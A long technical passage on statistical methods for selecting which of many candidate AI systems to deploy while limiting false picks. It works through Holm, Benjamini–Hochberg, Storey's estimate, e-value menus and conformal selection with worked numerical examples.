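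Holm's method passes every system that the Bonferroni method passes, and sometimes more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, then 0.05/18, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The threshold can rise because, if the method has made no mistake so far, every system it has passed is good, so only the remaining systems could be wrongly passed. Holm's method passes five of the twenty systems at the 5 percent limit and three at a 1 percent limit. Neither method requires assumptions about how the results are correlated.

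An organisation can set a separate bar for each harm, such as 1 percent for misleading advice and a much lower rate for dangerous instructions, and require every system to meet all of them. The null hypothesis is then that a system fails at least one bar, and the system's overall p-value is the largest of its p-values for the separate harms. No further correction for the number of harms is necessary. However, each extra bar makes it harder for good systems to pass. A system with a 95 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 77 percent chance of passing them all.

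The order of the steps matters if the organisation combines different kinds of limit. For example, it might pass ten systems on misleading advice, one of them wrongly, and then remove five of the correctly passed systems because they might give dangerous instructions. One of the remaining five was wrongly passed, so the share of wrongly passed systems has doubled from 10 to 20 percent. Applying the selection rule once, to the overall p-values, avoids this. A family-wise guarantee also still holds after the removal, because removing systems from a set with no false picks cannot add one.

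#### High-probability limits on the proportion

Controlling the false discovery exceedance is a compromise between the two approaches. The organisation sets a limit γ on the share of false picks and the highest probability α it will accept of exceeding that limit. *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (2021) recommends this when the share of false picks varies a lot from round to round. With γ at 10 percent and α at 5 percent, a single round has at least a 95 percent chance of keeping that share at or below 10 percent. Controlling the false discovery rate at 10 percent gives a much weaker guarantee for a single round. By Markov's inequality, it only ensures that the chance of half or more of the picks being false is at most 20 percent.

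Lehmann and Romano's method, which Hemerik describes, resembles Holm's but uses these thresholds for the i-th smallest p-value out of m:

cᵢ = (⌊γi⌋ + 1)α / (m + ⌊γi⌋ + 1 − i)

Here ⌊γi⌋ is γi rounded down, the most false picks allowed among i selections. The method is valid if the bad systems' results are independent of the good systems', as they are in the running example.

With γ at 10 percent, ⌊γi⌋ is zero until the tenth system, so the first nine thresholds are the same as Holm's and five systems pass. This is because one false pick among fewer than ten systems is more than 10 percent. *Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control* (2025) notes that exceedance control with γ at zero is family-wise control, and for a small pool a limit of 10 percent is nearly the same. Raising γ to 20 percent still lets only five systems pass. If the organisation also raises α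 to 10 percent, seven pass.

The method improves more on Holm when the pool is larger. On 31 hypotheses about property prices, Hemerik found that it made ten selections at γ = 10 percent, the same number as Holm. On 4,088 hypotheses about bacterial genes, it made 103 selections, compared with 53 for Holm.

Another method, due to Genovese and Wasserman, starts from a set with family-wise protection and adds systems to it. *Smoothed Nested Testing on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2019) explains that if the original set contains no false picks, adding up to γ/(1 − γ) times as many systems cannot push the proportion of false picks above γ, even if every addition is bad. With γ at 20 percent, one more system can be added to Holm's five. An organisation would naturally add one of the two systems with three failures, but the guarantee would also hold if it added the one with thirty.

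Organisations also choose on price or features after they have seen the safety results, and some bounds allow for this. *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (2018) describes limits that hold for every possible set at once, so the user can pick any set afterwards. In the version based on Holm's method, the limit on bad systems in a set is the number of its systems that Holm did not pass. With 95 percent confidence, the best five systems in the example include no bad ones, the best eight include at most three, and a set of four of Holm's five plus two cheaper alternatives includes at most two.

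Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, compared the two kinds of guarantee in medicine. Their example is a trial of less intensive treatment that should enrol only patients at low risk of an adverse event, with a target of at most 10 percent having one within three months. Limiting the false discovery rate usually selected more patients in simulations and real oncology data, but limiting the event rate with high probability gave a stronger guarantee. An organisation choosing AI systems would face the same trade-off, probably with far fewer candidates than they had patients.

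### Weighting mistakes by severity

Instead of setting separate limits, an organisation can weight each system by how much harm it would do if it were bad. The weighted proportion is the total weight of the false picks divided by the total weight of all the systems passed. Suppose the organisation passes eight systems, giving a medical assistant a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1 each. If only the medical assistant is bad, the ordinary proportion is 12.5 percent and the weighted one is 10/17, or 59 percent. The organisation has to set the weights before it sees the results, because otherwise it could lower the weight of any system that looked doubtful.

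Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, go further and replace the yes-or-no question of whether a selection is bad with a risk L between 0 and 1. They are concerned with a model that is already built, and with whether to trust its output in each new case. The true risk of a case is unknown when the decision is made. They define two measures:

- Marginal deployment risk is the average of L × ψ, where ψ is 1 if the case is deployed and 0 if it is not. It is the average risk per candidate, and candidates that are not deployed count as zero.
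- Selective deployment risk is the average, over repetitions, of the total risk of the deployed cases divided by the number deployed. If L is 1 for a false pick and 0 otherwise, this is the false discovery rate.

The same measures could apply to whole systems. With twenty candidates and a limit of 0.05, controlling the marginal risk keeps the expected total risk at or below 1 (20 × 0.05). If an organisation deployed only four systems, their average risk could be as high as 0.25. Controlling the selective risk would keep the average among deployed systems at or below 0.05, however many there were. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal measure for a fixed risk budget and the selective one when only low-risk cases should be deployed. But the budget depends on the number of candidates, so doubling that number doubles the total risk allowed.

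Their method uses a variant of the e-value. For each case with unknown risk L, they construct a non-negative number E such that the average of L × E is at most 1, so a large E suggests a low risk. To limit the marginal risk to α, they deploy a case only if E is at least 1/α. For every deployed case, α × E is at least 1, so L is at most α × L × E. Averaging both sides gives a marginal risk of at most α. To limit the selective risk, they apply the e-BH rule to the same kind of numbers. They compute these numbers from earlier cases with known risks, which must be exchangeable with the new cases.

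Bai and Jin tested the method on a language model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The model combined an image encoder with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. An automated labeller compared each report with an expert's on 14 medical findings. Each mismatch added 1 to the risk if the expert had marked the finding as present and one half otherwise, so the risk score weighted errors by severity. They sampled 600 cases and used 100 to tune measures of the model's uncertainty. They divided the other 500 at random into 200 for training a risk predictor, 100 for calibration and 200 for testing, and repeated this 100 times.

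The average risk stayed close to the chosen limits for both measures, and the method deployed a useful number of reports. Randomised versions of the selective rule came closer to the limit and deployed sets that were slightly more valuable, but the plain version did about as well with less error. Ranking reports by risk relative to their clinical value, rather than by risk alone, made no significant difference.

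This is good evidence that the method can work with only 100 calibration cases, but weaker evidence about choosing systems, because reports from one model on one dataset are much more alike than products from different vendors. Scoring risk numerically also doesn't rule out deploying one catastrophic system. A selective risk of 0.1 could mean nine harmless systems and one with the maximum risk. If the maximum stands for a catastrophe, ordinary failures must score close to zero, and the limit must be tiny to be useful.

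### Choosing the level after seeing the results

The guarantees based on p-values assume that the organisation fixes its level before seeing the results. In practice, it may notice seven promising systems in the results and choose a level that lets all seven through. Farzaneh and Simeone give the familiar example of a researcher who reports whichever level the result happens to meet, out of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001.

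If a single system is exactly at the bar and its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of a false pick at a fixed level equals that level, so their ratio is 1. With the three levels, the organisation claims 0.001 with probability 0.001, 0.01 with probability 0.009 and 0.05 with probability 0.04. Dividing each probability by its level and adding the results gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7, so the organisation makes 2.7 times as many mistakes as its stated levels allow.

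The result can be much worse with a pool of systems. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) describes someone who runs the BH rule at every level and reports the lowest level at which anything passes. If no system in the pool is safe, an organisation that does this deploys an unsafe system in every round, and in one round out of twenty it also reports a level below 5 percent.

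E-values allow the organisation to choose afterwards. Suppose it passes the r systems with the largest e-values. The level it must state is 20 divided by r times the smallest e-value among them. The twenty systems then give it this menu:

| Systems passed | Smallest e-value among them | Level to state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,129 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 621 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 123 | 3.2% |
| 7 | 24 | 12% |
| 8 | 4.8 | 52% |

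This is valid because the ratio of the false discovery proportion, V/r, to the stated level averages at most 1, however the organisation chooses from the menu. The ratio equals V times the smallest e-value, divided by 20. Each of the V false picks has an e-value at least that large, so the ratio is at most the sum of the bad systems' e-values, divided by 20. There are at most twenty bad systems, and the e-value of each averages at most 1, so the ratio also averages at most 1.

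Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, use a menu of this kind to select individual cases, and let the user pick the entry that best balances the size of the set against its stated level. They point out that the guarantee only approximately limits the false discovery rate. Suppose an organisation states a level of 10 percent in half of its rounds and makes no false picks, and states 50 percent in the other half and makes only false picks. The ratio of the false share to the stated level is 0 in half the rounds and 2 in the rest, so it averages 1 as required. Yet the false discovery rate is 50 percent, while the average stated level is 30 percent.

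*Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure* (2026) interprets the guarantee through the average of these ratios over many rounds, provided the stated levels do not get arbitrarily close to zero. It also shows that a more powerful version of the rule can, oddly, require a higher level to pass fewer systems. With three systems whose e-values are 1, 10 and 10, passing one requires a level of 2/11 (about 18 percent), but passing two requires only 1/7 (about 14 percent).

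An organisation can also choose the family-wise level after seeing the data. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) proves this for a method based on e-values, but p-value methods generally do not allow it. The methods in *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) and *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) let the user switch from one kind of error rate to another at that point. If an organisation discovered during testing that its systems could do more harm than it had assumed, it could move from a false discovery rate to a family-wise limit without retesting them.

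Even with this flexibility, an organisation still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under commercial pressure, it could pass eight systems, correctly state a level of 52 percent and deploy them all. To prevent that, it can set a maximum level before testing and choose only menu options within it. With a maximum of 10 percent, it could pass up to five of the twenty systems, and the two with three failures would have to wait for a longer test.

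## The Benjamini–Hochberg rule and how many systems it passes

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) rule is the standard way to limit the false discovery rate using p-values. If the organisation in the example fixes a level of 10 percent before testing, the rule passes eight of its twenty systems, compared with five from the e-value menu at the same level. But the simplest proof of the BH guarantee requires the systems' results to be independent, while the e-value guarantee holds without independence.

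### The steps

For m systems and a chosen level q, the organisation does the following:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and call them p(1), p(2) and so on up to p(m).
2. Find the largest k for which p(k) ≤ kq/m.
3. Pass the k systems with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, pass nothing.

With twenty systems and q at 10 percent, the limit is 0.005 for the first rank and rises by 0.005 with each rank. The table compares these limits with those of Holm's method, which controls the chance of any false pick. For systems tied on number of failures, the table shows only the last rank.

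| Rank k | Failures | p-value | BH limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.015 | 0.0056 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.0063 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.0071 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.0077 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.0083 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.129 | 0.050 | 0.0091 |

The eighth p-value is below its BH limit and every later one is above its limit, so eight systems pass. Holm's limits rise much more slowly, and only five systems pass. Bonferroni's limit is 0.005 at every rank, and five systems pass under it too.

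Because step 2 uses the largest k, a system can pass even if its p-value is above the limit for its rank. Hemerik gives an example with p-values of 0.007, 0.024, 0.030 and 0.185 and limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The second p-value is above its limit, but the third equals its limit, so the first three systems all pass. Holm's method stops at the first p-value above its limit, so with the same limits it would pass only the first system.

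The limits come from an estimate of the share of false picks. If all twenty systems were exactly at the bar, a cutoff of four failures would pass 20 × 0.0287, or 0.574 of them, on average. Eight systems met that cutoff, so even on this pessimistic assumption, the estimated share of false picks is 0.574/8, or 7.2 percent. The BH rule uses the loosest cutoff for which this estimate is no higher than q. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, makes the same calculation for a search of 6,033 genes for links to prostate cancer. Chance alone would have put about eight genes above a certain cutoff, and 49 were above it, so he estimated that about one in six was a false lead.

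| Level | Bonferroni passes | Holm passes | BH passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The BH rule gains nothing over Bonferroni at 1 percent, because its first limit is the same and only a few systems have small enough p-values. Its advantage grows as more systems do well. On 279 p-values from property sales, Hemerik found that the BH rule made 58 selections at the 5 percent level and Holm's method made 36. The BH rule gives a weaker guarantee, so these counts do not show that it is better.

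A statistician named Eklund used the steps of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for another purpose in the early 1960s, according to *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* (2010). *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* supplied the procedure's guarantee in 1995.

### What eight passes mean

The 10 percent limit applies only to the average share of bad systems among those that pass, taken over many rounds. The number of bad systems in a single round can vary widely, so 10 percent of eight, or 0.8, is not an upper limit on how many of these eight systems are bad.

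If each of the eight systems independently had a 10 percent chance of being bad, the organisation would have no false picks 43 percent of the time, one 38 percent, and two or more 19 percent.

The share of false selections varies less in larger pools. *False Discovery Rate Control*, a chapter of Efron's textbook on large-scale testing, simulates 3,000 independent tests, of which 150 have a real effect. At a level of 10 percent, the BH rule selected about 65 tests per round. The share of false ones averaged 9.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. The chapter suggests that a researcher can tell a colleague that an estimated 90 percent of the selections are real. That estimate is reasonable with 65 selections but rough at best with eight.

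The eight systems also differ in risk. Suppose half the pool has a true failure rate of 0.2 percent and the other half is exactly at the bar. A system with no failures then has about a 0.03 percent chance of being bad, while one with four failures has a 17 percent chance. Efron calls this chance the local false discovery rate. The BH rule controls an average over the whole set, so very strong results at the top can let a doubtful system at the bottom pass. An organisation that can do more testing should probably start with the last system to pass.

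### Why the limit holds

Wang (2022) gives a short proof for independent p-values in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*. Wang considers each bad system separately and works out how much it adds, on average, to the false discovery proportion.

Let j be a system that fails the bar, with p-value pⱼ. Let Rⱼ be the number of systems the rule would pass if pⱼ were replaced by zero and all the other p-values stayed the same. System j passes exactly when

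pⱼ ≤ qRⱼ/m

To see why, suppose system j passes. Its p-value is at or below the cutoff, so replacing it with zero doesn't change how many p-values are at or below that cutoff or any higher one. The rule therefore passes Rⱼ systems either way. Conversely, if pⱼ is at most qRⱼ/m, changing the zero back to pⱼ still leaves Rⱼ p-values at or below that cutoff, so the rule passes those Rⱼ systems, including j.

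In the example, replacing the p-value of the system with four failures leaves eight systems passing, so its limit is 0.040. Replacing the p-value of the system with five failures would let nine pass, so its limit is 0.045. Its actual p-value is 0.066, which is above that limit, so it does not pass.

Rⱼ depends only on the other systems' results. If those are independent of pⱼ, system j in effect faces a limit that the others have set without any knowledge of how it did. When Rⱼ equals r, the probability that j passes is at most qr/m, by the definition of a p-value. If it passes, it is one of r selections and adds 1/r to the false discovery proportion. Its average contribution is therefore at most:

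(1/r) × (qr/m) = q/m

The r cancels. When the other systems do well, a bad system faces a looser limit, but it also makes up a smaller share of the systems that pass. The contribution is at most q/m whatever the value of r, and adding it up over the m₀ systems that truly fail gives:

FDR ≤ (m₀/m)q

If twelve of the twenty systems are bad, the false discovery rate is at most 6 percent rather than 10. Wang shows that the rate equals this bound when every bad system's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the example the rate is lower, because failures come in whole numbers and most bad systems are strictly worse than the bar. The argument relies on the tests being independent. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) concerns correlated two-sided tests for which the limit does not hold.

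### How many systems pass

The number of systems that pass depends on the level, the length of the test and the mix of safe and unsafe systems in the pool. In a large pool, the number is fairly predictable.

Let F(t) be the share of all p-values in the pool that are at or below t. A cutoff of t passes mF(t) systems. The BH estimate of the number of false picks is mt, so the estimated share of false picks is t/F(t). Setting this equal to q gives the equation for the cutoff:

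F(t) = t/q

If the equation has several solutions, the rule uses the largest, t, and passes mt/q systems. Genovese and Wasserman (2002) studied how this solution, called the "deciding point," behaves in large pools in *Operating characteristics and extensions of the false discovery rate procedure*. Chi (2007) showed in *On the performance of FDR control* that the share of systems passed approaches t/q as the pool grows.

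If a fraction π of the systems are safe, F combines two distributions:

F(t) = π × F_safe(t) + (1 − π) × F_bad(t)

Suppose safe systems fail on 0.2 percent of prompts and bad ones fail on exactly 1 percent, which is the bar. The number of failures is always whole, so F rises in steps. The cutoff is the largest number of failures whose p-value, divided by q, is no more than the share of the pool with that many failures or fewer.

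Suppose a pool has 1,000 systems, 800 of them safe, each tested on 1,000 prompts, with q set at 10 percent. A cutoff of five failures has a p-value of 0.066, so the rule allows it only if at least 66 percent of the pool fails five or fewer prompts. About 98.4 percent of the safe systems and 6.6 percent of the bad ones do, which is 80 percent of the pool. A cutoff of six has a p-value of 0.129 and would require 129 percent of the pool, so five is the highest cutoff the rule allows.

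| Safe systems, of 1,000 | Prompts per system | Most failures allowed | Systems passed | False picks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 300 | none pass | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 5 | 800 | 13 |
| 800 | 3,000 | 22 | 816 | 16 |
| 200 | 300 | none pass | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 3 | 180 | 8 |
| 200 | 3,000 | 19 | 217 | 17 |

With 1,000 prompts, the rule allows five failures in the mostly safe pool but only three in the mostly unsafe one.

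Longer tests help more safe systems pass, but they do not reduce the share of unsafe systems among those selected. In the mostly unsafe pool, going from 1,000 to 3,000 prompts adds about 29 safe systems and nine unsafe ones. The unsafe share rises from 4.5 to 7.9 percent, just under the 8 percent bound, because systems can pass the longer test with an observed failure rate of up to 0.63 percent, instead of 0.3 percent.

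An organisation that wants fewer false picks should lower q and use the longer test. With q at 1 percent and 3,000 prompts, the rule would pass about 201 systems from the mostly unsafe pool, including one or two false picks. With 1,000 prompts, the same reduction in q would cut the number passed from 180 to about 82.

In real pools, most bad systems are worse than the bar, which reduces false picks. Some safe systems fail on 0.5 or 0.8 percent of prompts, so the rule is much less likely to pass them.

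### When the test is too short

With 300 prompts, the rule passes no systems in either of the large pools. An example with twenty systems shows why. A system with no failures on 300 prompts has a p-value of 0.049. The BH limit at rank k is 0.005k, which first exceeds 0.049 at rank ten, so no system can pass unless at least ten have no failures. A system with one or more failures has a p-value of at least 0.198 and cannot pass, because the limit at the last rank is 0.10.

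The rule tends to pass either many systems or none. If sixteen of the twenty systems have a failure rate of 0.2 percent and the other four are exactly at the safety bar, the rule passes none in about 60 percent of rounds and at least ten in the rest. When none pass, an organisation might conclude that its systems are unsafe, when the real problem is that the test was too short.

With fewer than 230 prompts, no system could pass, even if all twenty had perfect results. With 528 prompts, a system with perfect results could pass by itself. The organisation can do this calculation before testing by comparing (1 − τ)ⁿ with kq/m, where k is the smallest number of perfect results it would be willing to rely on.

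When every system gets 300 prompts, about 49 percent of the pool must have no failures before any system can pass. In a pool where 80 percent of systems are safe, only about 45 percent will have none, so adding more systems does not solve the problem. Chi found that many tests have a critical level of q. Below that level, as the number of candidates grows, the number of good selections stays bounded and power falls towards zero. Such a level exists when even the strongest possible result provides only limited evidence.

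For these tests, the strongest result is no failures, and its e-value, E, measures how strongly it favours a rate of 0.2 percent over 1 percent. The critical level is:

1 / [(1 − π) + πE]

With 300 prompts, E is about 11. The critical level is 10.9 percent in the pool where 80 percent of the systems are safe and 33 percent in the pool where 20 percent are, so a 10 percent level is too low for both. With 1,000 prompts, E is 3,129 and both critical levels are below 0.2 percent.

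With 300 prompts, the BH rule cannot pass any system in either pool, even one with perfect results. Only 2.2 percent of the systems with perfect results are bad in the mostly safe pool, so passing them all would be well within the 10 percent limit, while in the mostly unsafe pool 26 percent are bad. The rule passes neither group because it estimates the share of bad systems as if every system in the pool might be at the bar.

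### Estimating how many systems are bad

The BH rule limits the false discovery rate to (m₀/m)q, so if the organisation knew that only 20 percent of its systems were bad, it could run the rule at q = 50 percent and still keep the rate to 10 percent. It does not know this share, but the statistician John Storey proposed a way to estimate it from the p-values.

Safe systems mostly have small p-values, so the large ones come mainly from bad systems. If bad systems' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about half of them are above 0.5, and doubling the number above 0.5 gives a rough count of the bad systems. In general, for a threshold λ, the estimated share is:

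(1 + number of p-values above λ) / [m(1 − λ)]

The organisation then runs the BH rule at q divided by this estimate. The added 1 keeps the estimate above zero and is part of why the guarantee holds in small pools. Safe systems with p-values above λ only raise the estimate, which makes the rule stricter. *False Discovery Rate Control* explains that the limit still holds in that case if the results are independent.

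In the running example, the eight systems with ten or more failures have p-values above 0.5. The estimated bad share is 9/10, and the adjusted level is 11.1 percent. Passing a ninth system would require a level of 14.7 percent, so the adjustment does not let any more systems pass.

It makes a large difference in the mostly safe pool with 300 prompts. The estimated bad share there is about 27 percent, which raises the level to 37 percent and lets a system pass with up to one failure. The rule then passes about 742 of the 1,000 systems instead of none. Of those, 40 are bad, and the actual share of false picks is 5.3 percent.

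With longer tests, the adjustment is harder to justify. In the same pool with 1,000 prompts, it raises the number passed from 800 to 866, but only 13 of the extra systems are safe and 53 are bad. With 3,000 prompts, the ordinary rule already passes nearly every safe system, and the 64 systems that the adjustment adds are all bad. The false discovery rate stays below 10 percent throughout, so the guarantee holds, but with 3,000 prompts the organisation gains no safe systems by using up its allowance.

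In the mostly unsafe pool, the adjustment changes nothing at any of the three test lengths, so the adjustment is most useful when most candidates are safe and the test is too short to show that they are. *Asymptotic properties of false discovery rate controlling procedures under independence* (2008) compares several rules of this type and finds that the critical level can differ between them.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, estimate the bad share differently. Their method accepts labels produced by an AI model while limiting the share that are wrong, using a small set of examples with known answers. The ordinary BH rule would be very cautious here because AI models often label most examples correctly. If n₀ of the n known examples have wrong labels, the paper's estimate is (1 + n₀)/(1 + n), and the limit provably still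 holds when the known and new examples are independent draws from the same source. On a set of mathematics problems, with a limit of 5 percent, the method accepted 95 percent of the correct answers from a small reasoning model, compared with 43 percent for the best alternative tested. To use this method, an organisation choosing among whole systems would need a set of comparable systems whose true status it already knew, and few organisations have one.

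Storey's estimate is also risky in a small pool. Suppose each of the twenty systems failed nine of 1,000 prompts. Each p-value would be 0.457, meaning that a system at the bar does at least that well 46 percent of the time, and the ordinary BH rule would pass none of them. But because no p-value is above 0.5, the estimated bad share would be 1/10, which would raise the adjusted level to 100 percent and pass all twenty. If the test happened to include unusually easy prompts, every system's failure count would fall, which would lower the estimate when the results were least trustworthy.

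An organisation can reduce this risk by setting a maximum p-value before testing, such as 0.05, and not passing any system above it. This can only make the cutoff stricter. In the mostly safe pool with 300 prompts, only systems with no failures would pass, which is about 449 systems instead of 742.

### When a system's result depends on its rivals

Whether a system passes can depend on which other systems are in the pool, even if the system and its test stay the same. The system with four failures passes in the example, but it would be rejected if eight hopeless systems joined the pool, because the limit at the eighth rank would fall to 0.0286, just below the system's p-value of 0.0287. It would also be rejected if the four best systems withdrew. The rule rejects the system with five failures, but that system would pass if thirteen systems with perfect results joined, and a developer might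 add such systems on purpose.

Other corrections for multiple testing also make a system's cutoff depend on the other candidates to some degree. Bonferroni's cutoff depends on the number of candidates but not on how well they do, and Holm's depends on both. Only a fixed cutoff for each system avoids this dependence entirely, but it does not control the share of approved systems that are bad.

#### Borrowed evidence

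The argument for using the pool is that the share of safe systems in it is evidence about each one. Four failures in 1,000 prompts are about 4.8 times as likely from a system with a 0.2 percent failure rate as from one at the bar. A system with four failures therefore has about a 5 percent chance of being bad if 80 percent of the pool is safe, and about a 45 percent chance if only 20 percent is safe. A regulator that ignored the pool would treat the system the same way in both cases.

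Efron calls this indirect evidence and argues that it is often too valuable to ignore. In one example, he uses the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season. Moving each average towards the group average predicted the rest of the season with less than a third of the total squared error of the players' own averages. Although the players did not influence one another's batting, their combined averages showed how much of the early variation was luck.

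In another example, a drug trial gives a strongly positive result for a double dose but a p-value of 0.07 for a single dose. Efron thinks further testing would very probably show that the single dose works, because the double dose did. But he says the US Food and Drug Administration would not approve the single dose on that evidence, since it "by itself must prove its worth."

#### Fairness to the applicant

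The drug regulator's position has some merit. A developer whose system fails the BH rule may find that a rival passed with an identical result in an earlier round. The organisation cannot explain the decision by the developer's product alone, and the developer cannot know in advance what result it needs. Within a single round, the rule at least treats everyone the same, because a system that fails never has a lower p-value than one that passes.

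The calculation above also assumes that each system is like a random draw from the pool. Efron points out that this can be unfair to unusual cases. Roberto Clemente was known to be an exceptional hitter, but the group average lowered his predicted batting average to 0.294, and he hit 0.346 for the rest of the season. Similarly, a developer with an excellent safety record could reasonably object if many careless competitors make its test harder to pass.

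Borrowing can also help pass a system that should fail, especially if the pool combines different kinds of product. *Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) describes a comparison of brain scans from dyslexic and other children at 15,443 locations. A single BH analysis at 10 percent selected 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Analysing the halves separately selected 281 locations in the front and none in the back. In the combined analysis, the many strong results at the front had loosened the cutoff for the back, and the weak results at the back had tightened it for the front.

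The same thing could happen with the twenty systems. Suppose ten are recipe assistants, with 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 failures, and ten are medical assistants, with 3, 4, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 18, 22 and 30. Applied to all twenty together, the BH rule passes six recipe assistants and two medical ones. Applied to each group separately, it passes seven recipe assistants and no medical ones. The two medical assistants passed the combined test largely because the recipe assistants did well, so their passing would give a hospital little reassurance.

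Efron argues that separate analyses weaken control of the false discovery rate very little, so an organisation with clearly different kinds of system should usually screen them separately. It has to define the groups before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose them to favour the systems it hoped to pass. Very small groups lose most of the benefit of screening systems together.

Whether borrowing is fair depends partly on what the decision is for. A company choosing systems for its own use owes its suppliers no particular cutoff and has good reason to use all the information it has. A regulator that decides which systems may be sold has a stronger duty to treat similar systems alike. It could use earlier pools to choose a cutoff, publish it, and apply it to every applicant in the next round. Developers would then know what result they needed, but the limit on false picks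 would hold only if the new applicants were similar to the old ones.

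## Using past audits to predict which systems will pass a full one

An organisation that has already audited many systems thoroughly can use the results to predict how new systems would do in the same audit, and choose among them without auditing them all. This saves the most time when a full audit takes experts weeks and a quick screen, such as 100 automatically judged prompts, takes minutes.

Predictions can be wrong, so the organisation still has to limit the share of mistakes among the systems it chooses. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, addressed this problem for employers shortlisting job applicants and laboratories looking for drugs. Their method, conformal selection, converts the output of any predictor into p-values and then applies the BH rule.

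The null hypothesis is that a system would fail the full audit, and a false pick is a system that the organisation approves even though it would fail. Because an audit is a finite test, a system can pass it and still have a true failure rate above the safety bar. Conformal selection does not count such a system as a mistake, so its guarantee covers only failures that the audit would catch.

### From a prediction to a p-value

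The organisation needs past systems that went through both the cheap screen and the full audit. It then takes these steps:

1. Divide the past systems at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Use the training set to build a predictor that turns screening results into a score. A higher score means that the system is more likely to clear the audit.
3. Score the calibration systems and the new candidates.
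4. Give each candidate a p-value, using the formula below.
5. Apply the BH rule to the p-values.

The simplest formula comes from Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, who use the method on the outputs of language models. With n calibration systems, it is:

p = (1 + number of past failures that scored at least as high as the candidate) / (n + 1)

Suppose the calibration set has 19 systems. Twelve passed the audit, and the seven that failed had scores of 0.81, 0.64, 0.52, 0.40, 0.33, 0.21 and 0.10. The organisation has five new candidates and sets q at 20 percent.

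| Candidate | Score | Past failures scoring at least as high | p-value | BH limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.88 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.70 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.50 | 3 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.30 | 5 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 0.20 |

The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so A, B and C pass.

The p-value's validity follows from ranking one candidate and the 19 past systems together by score, including only those that fail the audit. A candidate that would fail gets a p-value of 2/20 or less only if it ranks in the top two. If the candidate is exchangeable with the past systems, it is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the chance that it would fail and rank in the top two is at most 2/20. The argument works for any other number in place of two, and it does not require an accurate predictor. With a poor predictor,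 the organisation would pass few systems, but the limit on false picks would still hold.

This p-value differs slightly from an ordinary one because it limits the chance that a candidate would both fail the audit and get a small p-value. For a p-value of 0.05 or less, that chance is at most 5 percent. Among only the candidates that would fail, small p-values can be more common. Jin and Candès give an example in which more than 9 percent of the failing cases have a p-value of 0.05 or less. The calculation already accounts for the share of past systems that failed, much as Storey's adjustment does for the ordinary BH rule.

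### The limit set by few audits

A candidate that outscores every past failure gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1). With 50 calibration systems, that is 1/51, or about 0.0196. For 20 candidates at q = 10 percent, the BH limit first exceeds this at the fourth rank, where it is 0.02. One, two or three such candidates therefore cannot be selected by themselves, but four can. Eight candidates can also be selected if at most one past failure scored as high as the lowest-scoring of them, because 2/51 (about 0.039) is just below the eighth limit of 0.04.

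| Calibration systems | Smallest p-value | Fewest of 20 candidates that can pass at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.100 | 20 |
| 19 | 0.050 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 4 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 2 |
| 199 | 0.005 | 1 |

At a 10 percent level, no candidate can pass if there are fewer than nine calibration systems. Adding candidates does not help. With 50 calibration systems, for example, either at least about a fifth of the candidates pass or none do, whatever the size of the pool. These calibration counts exclude the audits that the organisation used to train the predictor.

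The main version of the method in Jin and Candès partly avoids this limit by multiplying the added 1 in the formula by a random number between 0 and 1. A single candidate that outscores all 50 past systems then has about a 26 percent chance of passing by itself. The guarantee still holds, but a developer could reasonably object if their system failed because of a random number.

Small calibration sets cause another problem, because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as candidates. On average, the chance that a new candidate would fail the audit but outscore all 50 past systems that failed is at most 1/51. But about one in 22 sets of 50 audits contains so few high-scoring failures that the chance is above 6 percent. An organisation that relies on the same 50 audits for years could be using one of those sets the whole time. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery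 Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share of false picks that hold at every cutoff at once, which would help an organisation compare possible selections.

### One calibration set for all the candidates

The p-values are not independent, because the organisation compares every candidate with the same past systems. If the calibration set happens to include a failure with a score of 0.95, every candidate that scores below 0.95 gets a larger p-value than it would without that failure.

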